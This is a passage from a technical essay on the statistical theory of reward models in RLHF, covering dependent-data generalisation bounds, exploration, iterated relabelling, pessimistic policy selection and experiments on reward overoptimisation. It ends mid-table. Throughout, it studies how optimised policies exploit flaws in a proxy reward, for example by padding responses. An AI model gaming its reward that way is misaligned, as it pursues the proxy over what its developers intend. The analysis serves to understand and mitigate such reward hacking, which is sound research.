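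When labelling is repeated, let comparison t come from a distribution P_t that may depend on all earlier comparisons. Take one linear reward model with weights w, fixed in advance, and consider the difference

L(P_t, w) − ℓ(w·z_t),

where z_t is again the feature difference of the pair. Given everything that happened before, this difference has an expected value of zero, however developers arrived at P_t. Probabilists call such terms martingale differences. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives their average the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent terms. For a reward model fixed in advance, 10,000 dependent comparisons are as good as 10,000 independent ones.

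The difficulty begins with the supremum over a class. To bound it, the classical proof uses a symmetrisation step that swaps a comparison zᵢ with an imaginary replacement z′ᵢ and leaves the rest of the sample unchanged. With repeated labelling, later comparisons depend on earlier ones, so a different third comparison would have led to a different reward model, policy and fourth comparison.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, handle this by replacing the sample with a binary tree. The root holds the first comparison. Each node has two successors, one for each value of the random sign at that node, so the comparison at step t is a function z_t(s) of the earlier signs s₁, …, s_(t−1). The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class F is

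R_seq = sup over trees of E sup over f in F of (1/T) Σ s_t f(z_t(s)).

For any process that generates the data, the expected largest average martingale difference in the class is at most 2R_seq. A matching lower bound shows that a uniform law holds for every process exactly when R_seq tends to zero. If all nodes at the same level of the tree hold the same comparison, the expression for R_seq reduces to the one for classical Rademacher complexity.

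For linear functions with both norms at most 1, the tree does not loosen the bound. Each node depends only on earlier signs, so the cross terms in the expected squared length of (1/T) Σ s_t z_t(s) still average to zero, and R_seq is at most 1/√T. The contraction step, which removed the loss function, is harder to extend to trees. It relied on swapping two weight vectors while the other terms stayed the same, but here the later comparisons differ between the two branches. The general replacement by Rakhlin and colleagues includes a factor that exceeds 5,000 at T = 90,000.

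The logistic loss does not need that replacement, because it equals a power series, log 2 − t/2 + t²/8 − t⁴/192 + …, and each power of w·z is a linear function of products of features. Applying the linear calculation to each term gives an expected deviation of at most 1.26/√T, or 0.004 nats for 90,000 comparisons. The feedback between reward model and data therefore hardly affects the sampling gap for this class.

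Covering numbers also have a sequential version. A sequential cover is a set of trees with real numbers at the nodes, such that for every function and every path, some tree stays close to the function's values along that path. Different paths may use different trees, so the cover need not match a function at all 2ᵀ − 1 nodes at once. Dudley's entropy integral carries over with these covers. Bounds for neural networks with limited weights also carry over and shrink like 1/√T up to logarithms, but their constants are so large that at T = 90,000 each layer multiplies the bound by more than 10,000, even if its weights have norm 1.

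### A class that fails only when the data react

Glivenko and Cantelli proved the original uniform law for the class of thresholds on an interval, but this class does not satisfy the sequential uniform law. Suppose a reward model accepts a response if its length x, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is at most a cutoff θ. With 90,000 independent responses, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound puts every cutoff's error rate on the sample within about 0.04 of its expected error rate.

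Now let each response depend on the labels so far, and let the annotator choose every label by tossing a fair coin. The first response has length ½. If its label is "acceptable", the next response has length ¾, and otherwise ¼. The length of each later response is the midpoint of the range of cutoffs that fit all the labels so far. Some cutoff therefore always fits every label, and the training error is 0. But because the labels are coin tosses, every cutoff has an expected error of ½ in every round, so the gap between training error and expected error stays at ½ however long the process runs.

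The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree on which a class can produce every pattern of labels. It is infinite for thresholds, although their VC dimension is 1. Rakhlin and colleagues point out that replacing the step with a ramp of fixed slope makes the class sequentially learnable. Bisection then soon reaches responses so similar that each function in the class must give them nearly the same value.

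The same contrast arises between two measures of a reward model's error. A linear reward model with just two features can rank pairs by a threshold, since a feature difference of (1, −x) and weights of (θ, 1) give a score difference of θ − x. A sequential uniform law holds for this model's logistic loss but not for its pairwise accuracy.

This failure is unlikely to matter much in practice. It requires ever finer distinctions between responses, and if lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the bisection is guaranteed to continue for only nine rounds. It also requires the comparisons to change in response to every label, whereas developers usually collect large batches. Within a batch the policy is fixed, so given the earlier batches, the comparisons are i.i.d. and the classical theorems apply. For ten batches of 9,000, applying the linear bound to each batch gives 0.038 nats at 95% confidence,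 compared with 0.011 for a single i.i.d. sample of 90,000.

### The next policy is not in the average

All these bounds concern the average of L(P_t, r) over the distributions that the policy has already visited. If a reward model's excess loss over the true reward averages 0.01 nats across ten equal rounds, it can still be 0.1 in one of them. The bounds don't limit the excess loss in the eleventh round, because the policy trained on that reward model may produce responses unlike any that annotators have seen. Repeated labelling adds each round's test distribution to the next round's training data, but the transfer gap reappears when the policy changes again.

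To bound it, theorists count how many times the next round can bring a surprise. The eluder dimension is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier inputs can still differ on the next. Xiong and colleagues explain the linear case. Let

M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

summed over the comparisons so far, with λ a small positive number. If two weight vectors differ by Δ, their total disagreement on past data is √(ΔᵀMΔ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their disagreement on a new pair z is at most

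√(zᵀM⁻¹z) · √(ΔᵀMΔ).

The first factor measures the uncertainty about the new pair. Adding a pair with uncertainty above c multiplies the determinant of M by more than 1 + c², but the determinant cannot keep growing that fast when feature differences have length at most 1. With ten features and λ = 1, their lemma implies that at most 228 comparisons can have uncertainty above ½, regardless of the total number collected. With 1,000 features, the limit is about 23,000.

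In the padding example, the reward model can therefore be badly wrong only briefly. If the data contain no padded response, a pair of one padded and one ordinary response has an uncertainty of 0.8. This falls to 0.29 after ten such pairs and to 0.10 after 100. Only pairs that mix the two kinds reduce this uncertainty, so developers cannot draw both responses from a policy that pads everything.

Both online theories therefore specify how to draw the second response. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, draw the first response from the current policy and the second from the reference policy, and warn that drawing both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration. Xiong and colleagues also draw the second response from the reference policy if the initial data have good coverage. Otherwise, they draw it from a separate policy, chosen to make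 the comparison as uncertain as possible within a limit on its KL divergence from the main policy.

With this exploration, Xiong and colleagues' guarantee needs no coverage condition on the initial data. For ten features, weights of norm at most 1 and a shortfall of order 0.1, it requires 36 batches of about 26,000 comparisons each, ignoring constants. The guarantee holds for at least one of the policies produced during training, and developers have to use validation data to find which one. It also depends on the reward being linear in the features. There is no formula for the uncertainty of a neural network, so developers use heuristics such as ensembles, whose members can share the errors that exploration should expose.

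### Overrated and underrated responses

Ordinary optimisation finds responses that the reward model overrates and makes them common. If annotators then compare these responses with others, the next reward model can correct the error. Underrated responses get no such correction, because the policy avoids them and so nobody labels them.

Xie and colleagues give an example with only two responses, where the reference policy almost never produces the better one. They prove that iterated DPO without deliberate exploration can, with constant probability, stay at least ⅛ below the best achievable objective value for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds of one comparison each.

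The proposed remedy adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. This term penalises the policy for giving high probability to responses already sampled from the reference policy, which pushes probability towards less familiar responses. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the policy class's coverability, which is the largest density ratio between any policy in the class and a data distribution chosen to minimise that ratio. In the two-response example, coverability is at most 2 because the data distribution can weight both responses equally, whereas the density ratio relative to the reference policy is exponential in 1/β.

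An exploration bonus does the opposite of pessimism, which protects a policy when no more labels will be collected. It rewards the policy for producing responses whose scores may be wrong, which makes sense only if annotators will judge those responses before deployment. The evidence that it helps in practice is also thin. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised scores from 24.9 to 27.2 on one chat benchmark and from 27.3 to 29.4 on another, but Xie and colleagues caution that different random seeds can change such results by 3 or 4 points.

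### Four rounds of labelling and retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most direct experiment on overoptimisation across rounds, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

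In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high KL divergence in every version that reset the policy to its supervised starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

One version trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. It used no more data than the first round, so its better result must come from where the comparisons were collected, which suggests a smaller transfer gap. However, this is the configuration with only four seeds. Drawing the same number of comparisons from all rounds did slightly better. Pooling every comparison did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. The sampling gap therefore probably mattered too, as expected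 with reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons. A control with 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy would have separated the two effects.

When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did not clearly improve on using the latest one. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

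The policy's starting point also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from an interpolation between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model was most reliable. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got better results by continuing with the latest policy and moving the KL reference to it. The results probably differ because of how far each round ran, since Wolf and colleagues' policies had often passed their peak before the next round began.

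### Why pooling the rounds can stabilise them

Wolf and colleagues relate repeated rounds to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later used on. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produces gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy. They note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

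In the example of the straight line fitted to a curved reward for length, suppose developers restart from the 200-word reference policy in every round, with β = 0.4. The stable policy then averages 256 words.

| Policy | Mean length, line fitted to the latest responses | Mean length, line fitted to all responses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200 | 200 |
| Round 1 | 325 | 325 |
| Round 2 | 169 | 247 |
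| Round 3 | 364 | 248 |
| Round 4 | 120 | 250 |

When the line is fitted only to the latest responses, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. A larger sample from each round would not stop this oscillation, because the table already assumes unlimited data. Pooling the responses from all rounds makes each new batch a smaller share of the data, so the line changes less and the policy settles.

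Rounds without outside labels show that stability alone does not make a policy good. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse language models whose reward is the log-probability they assign to their own responses. They prove that the influence of a poor initial model on their error bound decays exponentially with the number of rounds, but they measure error relative to the model's own preferences. In the exact solution, each round raises every probability to a fixed power above 1 and renormalises. If that power is 2 and the initial policy pads 60% of its responses, three rounds raise the share to 96%.

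## Guarantees that combine capacity with coverage

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to collect new labels on the policy's own outputs. Developers who cannot do this have to choose a policy using the comparisons they already have. One rule for choosing is pessimism, under which developers judge each policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data instead of by the best estimate. Covering numbers help define this rule by determining which reward models count as consistent.

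### From likelihoods to a policy

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind for general function classes. It leaves the constants unspecified, so the version below gives explicit constants for a linear class.

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood on m comparisons, then keep every model in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. These models form the confidence set, and ζ must be large enough for the set to contain the true reward r*. For any fixed model r, consider the probability that r gives to the observed labels divided by the probability that r* gives them. If the labels follow r*, this ratio has an expected value of 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. In a class of N models, the probability that any model's ratio exceeds N/δ is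 therefore at most δ, so with ζ = log(N/δ) the set contains r* with probability at least 1 − δ.

An infinite class must be covered with brackets, which are pairs of lower and upper bounds on the predicted preference probabilities. If each bracket has width at most 1/m, replacing a model by the upper end of its bracket raises the expected ratio from 1 to at most (1 + 1/m)ᵐ, which is below e. The radius becomes log(eN/δ), where N is now the bracketing number, the fewest brackets that cover the class.

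**Accuracy under P.** The square root of the same ratio has an expected value that shrinks exponentially with m for any model whose predictions differ from those of r*. Splitting δ between the two arguments, so that ζ = log(2eN/δ), it follows that every model r in the set satisfies

E_P[(Δr − Δr*)²] ≤ 3κ² · log(2eN/δ)/m.

Here Δr is the difference between r's scores for the two responses in a pair, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible values of Δr.

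For each policy π, let V(π) be the smallest value of E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] over all r in the set. The reference policy's reward must be subtracted because comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

**The policy.** Developers choose the policy π̂ with the highest V. Let J(π) be the true reward of π minus that of the reference policy. Then for any other policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − V(π*).

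The first step holds because r* is in the set, so V(π̂) cannot exceed J(π̂). The second holds because π̂ maximises V. The right-hand side is the most by which any model in the set underrates π*. To bound it, let C_F be the largest ratio, over models in the class, of the mean error on π* (relative to the reference policy) to the root-mean-square error in Δr under P. The result is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C_F · κ · √(3·log(2eN/δ)/m).

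A policy that maximises the fitted reward has no such guarantee, because the bound would also include the error in that policy's estimated reward. With pessimism, the bound depends on coverage only for π*, the comparison policy. If π* is the reference policy, C_F is zero, so with high probability the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the reference.

### The padded responses, with numbers

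In the running example, a two-feature linear class contains both the true reward and the faulty model that overrates padded responses. For d features and norms of at most 1, the bracketing number is at most (3m)ᵈ. With m = 90,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, log N is 25 and ζ is about 30 nats. If π* produces only the best ordinary responses, its C_F is 1.2. Those responses have a true reward of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy.

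| Change to the example | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| 100 times as many comparisons | 0.022 |
| 20 features instead of 2, with the same coverage | 0.57 |
| Weights of norm up to 3 instead of 1 | 0.9 |
| π* pads every response | 3.6 |

The first bound equals the whole possible gain of 0.20, so 90,000 comparisons guarantee almost nothing beyond matching the reference policy. Larger weights weaken the guarantee because they raise κ from 5 to 22. When one response nearly always wins, the labels provide little information about how much better it is. In the last row, C_F is 22. If people strongly preferred padding, pessimistic training might never detect it.

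The pessimistic policy does better than its bound. The faulty weights typically have a log-likelihood about 22 nats below that of the correct weights, which is close enough to keep them in the set. But the set also contains the correct weights, and under them a policy that only pads is 0.5 worse than the reference. That policy's V is therefore −0.5 or lower, while V for the best ordinary responses is about 0.14. The pessimistic policy therefore never pads, and it wouldn't pad even if the sample contained no padded responses.

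### Parameters that converge and a policy that fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the linear case, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) with known features φ. They show that maximum likelihood recovers θ at the usual rate, but only in a norm weighted by the data:

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/m),

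where Σ is the average over pairs of the feature difference times its transpose. To show that this is not enough for a good policy, they construct an example with four responses (a third feature, zero for all of them, is left out here).

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | m − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | m − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
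| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Comparing A with B tests only the second weight. The first weight is −1, and its estimate depends on a single comparison, which B wins with probability 0.27. In a large sample, a win for B makes the estimated first weight positive. The greedy policy then chooses A or B, and loses at least 1 relative to D. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 at every sample size.

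The estimate still converges in the weighted norm. With their limit on the size of θ, the first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but only one comparison in m depends on it. At m = 90,000, this error adds 0.008 to the root-mean-square error. The same thing happens with a rarely compared response, except that here A appears in nearly every comparison and the data lack any good test of A against C or D.

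In a linear class the confidence set can be an ellipsoid, and the lowest reward has a closed form. If v is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector, it is

θ̂·v − f · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where f is the radius of the ellipsoid, of order √(d/m). With C as the reference, the square root is about 1 for D and about √m for A and B. The penalty on D therefore vanishes as the data grow, while the penalties on A and B do not. Whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*, the values of A and B cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, and C has a value of exactly 0. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1.

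Zhu and colleagues also prove that, among problems where this coverage term is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below order Λ√(d/m). Pessimism achieves this rate up to constants. In the linear case, the best possible guarantee therefore depends on the product of the coverage term Λ and the capacity term √(d/m).

### Extrapolation depends on the class

A pessimistic method can safely choose D even though no annotator saw it. D's features equal A's minus B's, so every comparison of A with B is also evidence about how D compares with C. A well-specified linear model extrapolates in this way whenever the training pairs span the feature directions that the policy uses, even if the policy's responses were unlikely to appear in the training data.

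We now add one feature to the class, equal to 1 for D and 0 for the other responses. The true reward is still in the class, every comparison fits as before, and log N grows only modestly. But the data don't constrain the new weight, so C_F for D becomes infinite. In this example, the extra flexibility weakens the guarantee far more through coverage than through the covering number.

Neural networks can represent many such features. For an unrestricted class, C_F equals √((E_P[w²] − 1)/2), where w is the density ratio from the earlier bounds. In that class, a policy that produces only the best thousandth of ordinary responses has a C_F of 22, compared with 1.2 in the two-feature class. Zhan and colleagues recover the linear result up to logarithmic factors. They also show that C_F is at most the square root of the largest density ratio when the reference distribution is one of those that supplied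 the data.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that, for long responses, data that cover each token choice separately may not be enough, even if the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step. When the ratios per step are bounded only by some number c above 1, there are problems where every method has an expected loss of order min(c − 1, 1), regardless of the number of comparisons. Annotators who compare whole responses reveal only differences in total reward, which may not determine the rewards of individual steps.

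### A penalty in place of the set

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a similar guarantee without searching a confidence set. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the chi-squared bound limits the mean error on a policy π to C(π)·ε, where C(π) is its coverage coefficient. For any β > 0,

C(π)·ε ≤ β·C(π)² + ε²/(4β).

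The estimated reward minus the right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the true reward, for every policy at once. The last term is the same for all policies, so maximising E_π[r̂] − β·C(π)² is a form of pessimism. Its loss relative to any π* is at most

C(π*)·ε + β·C(π*)² + ε²/(4β),

or 2C(π*)·ε at the best β. Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same three terms. In their version ε² is of order log(number of policies in the class)/m, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For infinite classes a covering number takes the place of the number of policies.

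They criticise the KL penalty for letting density ratios grow too fast. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exact KL solution can make a response up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the ratio is at most of order 1 + 1/β, or 11.

Their example has a safe response with reference probability ½ and true reward ½. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2m), one with true reward 1 and the other with true reward 0. All other responses have true reward 0. With probability about 13%, the m comparisons contain neither rare response, and training may then overrate the worthless one. If it does and β is below 1/(2 log m), a KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare response more probability than the safe one. At m = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.07.

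A larger β avoids the trap but makes the policy respond weakly to rewards that the data determine well. A second prompt, with two equally likely responses whose rewards are known exactly, illustrates this effect. The next table gives the larger of the losses on the two prompts, where β is chosen to minimise this larger loss and the gap between the two known rewards is chosen to maximise the loss on the second prompt.

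| Comparisons | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |

A thousand times as much data reduces the KL policy's loss by a factor of only 2.5, because β cannot fall faster than about 1/log m. With the chi-squared penalty, β and the loss both fall like 1/√m.

The practical algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's expression for the reward, β·log(π/π₀), with β·(π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)) and clips large reward differences. The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses probability zero, and the policy would no longer determine their rewards.

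### The supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a softer version of the confidence set. An adversary chooses the reward model that minimises the sum of its training loss and the policy's reward relative to a baseline distribution of responses. The policy maximises its reward, less a KL penalty, against this adversary.

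Suppose the order of the two choices can be swapped. For a given reward r, the best policy π satisfies r = β·log(π/π₀) + β·log Z and achieves an objective of β·log Z, where Z is the normalising factor as before. Subtracting the baseline's average reward leaves −β times the baseline's average of log(π/π₀), which is, up to a constant, β times the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses. The adversarial problem therefore reduces to the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised loss, which is easy to compute.

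Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only comparison in the preference data favours the first response over the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability minimises DPO's loss. One such policy splits the probability evenly between the first and third responses, for an expected reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. Adding the supervised loss on preferred responses moves all the probability to the first response.

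Liu and colleagues give a loss of order C²·√(capacity of the reward class/m), where C measures how well the comparisons cover the competing policy. In their experiments, training with the combined loss improved on DPO for two series of chat models. Huang and colleagues object that the existing guarantees require a convex class of policies, which language models do not form, and they construct a case where the method fails without convexity. Their objection undermines the guarantee more than the practice, since the supervised term may still help guard against the failure in the three-response example, even if it does not always amount to pessimism.

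### Cautious best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied pessimism to individual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use the network's prediction error on a new response to measure how unusual it is. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest value of the reward model's score minus λ times this error.

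They tested a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

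The penalty reduces overoptimisation, but on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than correcting it. Much of the benefit may come from preferring typical, correctly formatted answers. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required answer format. The features matter too. With a random network as the target, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 75%.

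The theorem assumes that responses are normally distributed feature vectors and that the true reward is linear. The learned reward is exactly right within a subspace that contains everything relevant to the true reward, but may be arbitrarily wrong outside it. The predictor learns only from responses in the subspace, so its error approximates how far a response lies outside it. The pessimistic choice then has a true reward at most a constant below that of the best of the n responses, while the gap for ordinary best-of-n grows like √(log n).

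Under these assumptions, the true reward from ordinary best-of-n still rises with n, as in the earlier example of independent normal errors, so the theorem does not cover overoptimisation. The constant also grows with the number of irrelevant directions. With one such direction, and variance 1 for both the error and the true reward, the guaranteed true reward exceeds that of ordinary best-of-n once n reaches about 200. With the same error variance but 100 irrelevant directions, the smallest penalty the theorem allows yields about a tenth less true reward than ordinary best-of-n at n = 1,000, because most of the penalty is noise. Neither the number of preference comparisons nor the capacity of the reward class appears in the result.

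### Intractable sets, unknown coverage and assumed truth

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their planning step is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty. Yu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all avoid the set, but their methods have drawbacks. For example, chi-squared regularisation uses the raw density ratio, so it cannot benefit from the kind of extrapolation that made D safe.

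Large networks make pessimism difficult because of their capacity as well as the computation required. If log N grows with the number of parameters as in the linear formula, a network with 3 million parameters has a radius of about 37 million nats. A model that scores all responses equally is at most 62,000 nats below the maximum log-likelihood on 90,000 comparisons, so the set would exclude almost nothing and the pessimistic policy would be the reference policy. A class of models with 80-bit descriptions, like the most compressed safety classifiers, would have a radius of about 59 nats. Pessimism thus needs a tight measure of capacity at least as much as ordinary generalisation bounds do.

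Nobody can check coverage beforehand, because it depends on a good policy that developers have yet to find. The confidence-set method can be used without knowing coverage. Its guarantee holds for every π* simultaneously, and V(π̂) is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy, 0.14 in the padded example. This limitation matters more for the chi-squared method, because the best β depends on C(π*), and Huang and colleagues do not know how to select β from data. If C(π*) is unknown, their bound grows with C² instead of C.

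The assumption that the class contains the true reward is harder to defend. In the example of a straight line fitted to a curved reward for length, more comparisons shrink the confidence set around the wrong line, so pessimism leads to ever longer responses. The chi-squared argument still holds because it uses only the total error ε, which can include misspecification. But β must then stay in proportion to ε instead of shrinking with m, and the guarantee can be vacuous. In the same example, ε is still 0.35 with unlimited data. The ideal policy, which averages 300 words, has a coverage coefficient of 7.4, so the bound on the loss is 5.2, although that policy improves on the reference by only 1.

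## What experiments show about capacity, data and distance

The theory so far suggests three sources of failure, each with a different experimental pattern. If the sampling gap dominates and the number of parameters measures capacity, larger reward models should fail sooner for a fixed number of comparisons. The bound √(d/m), for example, is about 32 times larger for 3 billion parameters than for 3 million. If poor coverage dominates, failure should grow with the policy's distance from its reference. If misspecification dominates, larger reward models should fail later, because a richer class can come closer to the true reward.

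More comparisons should help in the first two cases. They shrink the sampling gap and lower the training-distribution error that the coverage coefficient multiplies. Under misspecification, the benefit should stop once training has found the best function in the class.

### Larger reward models failed later

Gao and colleagues varied size, data and distance in the founding study of overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Writing s for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas described the gold score well:

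best-of-n: s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: s(α − β log s).

The coefficient α sets the early rise and β sets the later decline. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using data only up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), but it also predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The second formula cannot be correct near the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite.

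The best-of-n curve peaks at s = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β with α fixed would double the best gold score and allow four times as much KL divergence before the decline. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and a single α fitted every proxy size for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score declined, which is the opposite of what using parameter count as the measure of capacity would suggest.

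Distance predicted the gold score well within each method but not across methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. This fits the covariance identity, in which the size of the shift is only one factor in the mean error.

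Policy size hardly mattered. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better score.

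Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and the amount of data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this in the gold scores at n = 1,000. The chi-squared bound gives some reason to expect something similar. At a fixed n, the upper limit on its coverage coefficient is the same for every reward model, so the bound varies only with the error under the training distribution.

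Their formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of what relabelling is worth. Suppose developers split the same total distance s into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, with α and β unchanged. Adding up the rounds gives

s(α − β log s + β log k).

A second round adds 0.69βs to the final gold score, and a fourth adds only 0.29βs. Most of the improvement also came early in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, although their best results came from restarting the policy each round.

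### Parameter count is not effective capacity

A defender of the capacity account can reply that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of capacity. Compression bounds count only the change that training makes to a pretrained network, and a better pretrained network may need a smaller change to fit the same comparisons.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues cannot test this reply, because the number of parameters and the quality of the pretrained network changed together. It was also unlikely to show harm from extra capacity, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score and so contained no random noise for a flexible model to fit. The gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies, so larger proxies may have matched it better simply because they resembled it more, which would be a reduction in misspecification.

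Comparisons between public reward models suggest that pretraining matters more than size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that larger reward models scored higher on their benchmark, and they attribute this to stronger base models. In mathematics, however, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on responses altered to exploit typical weaknesses. On most kinds of alteration, a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters.

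These results count against bounds that grow with the number of parameters, which were already vacuous for neural networks. They leave open whether a better measure of capacity would predict failure. To test that, researchers would need to start from one pretrained network, limit how much fine-tuning could change it, and vary the limit while keeping the comparisons the same.

### Ten times the data, a fifth more reward

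Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. There is a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. Developers pick M pairs without knowing the rewards and learn which response in each pair is better. The reference policy also ignores the rewards. Then any policy that uses the comparisons gains at most

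σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the reference policy.

The KL half of the bound follows from the change-of-measure inequality that gave σ√(2·KL) earlier. For the other half, note that M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any response outside those pairs, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The most a policy can hope for is the best of the compared responses that are possible answers to the prompt. Let Z be the gain from that response, or zero if nothing better than average is available. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any t > 0,

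E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives the bound.

With 90,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data support a gain of at most 3.2σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 5.2 nats cannot raise this limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit rises by a fifth to 3.9σ, and the useful divergence rises to 7.5 nats. Aouad and colleagues show that comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses achieves the bound up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

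The theorem contains no function class, covering number or Rademacher complexity. It also does not explain overoptimisation. The proxy in the construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so for any policy the expected score equals the expected true reward. Optimising this proxy harder may stop raising the expected true reward, but it cannot lower it. The expected true reward can fall only with a proxy that makes worse use of the comparisons.

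Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on these, then optimised against each proxy with either best-of-n, up to n = 8,192, or an exponential tilt of the reference policy's responses. They recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy and fitted a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. The next table gives R², the share of variance that each curve explains.

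| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M | p-value, √log M against log M |
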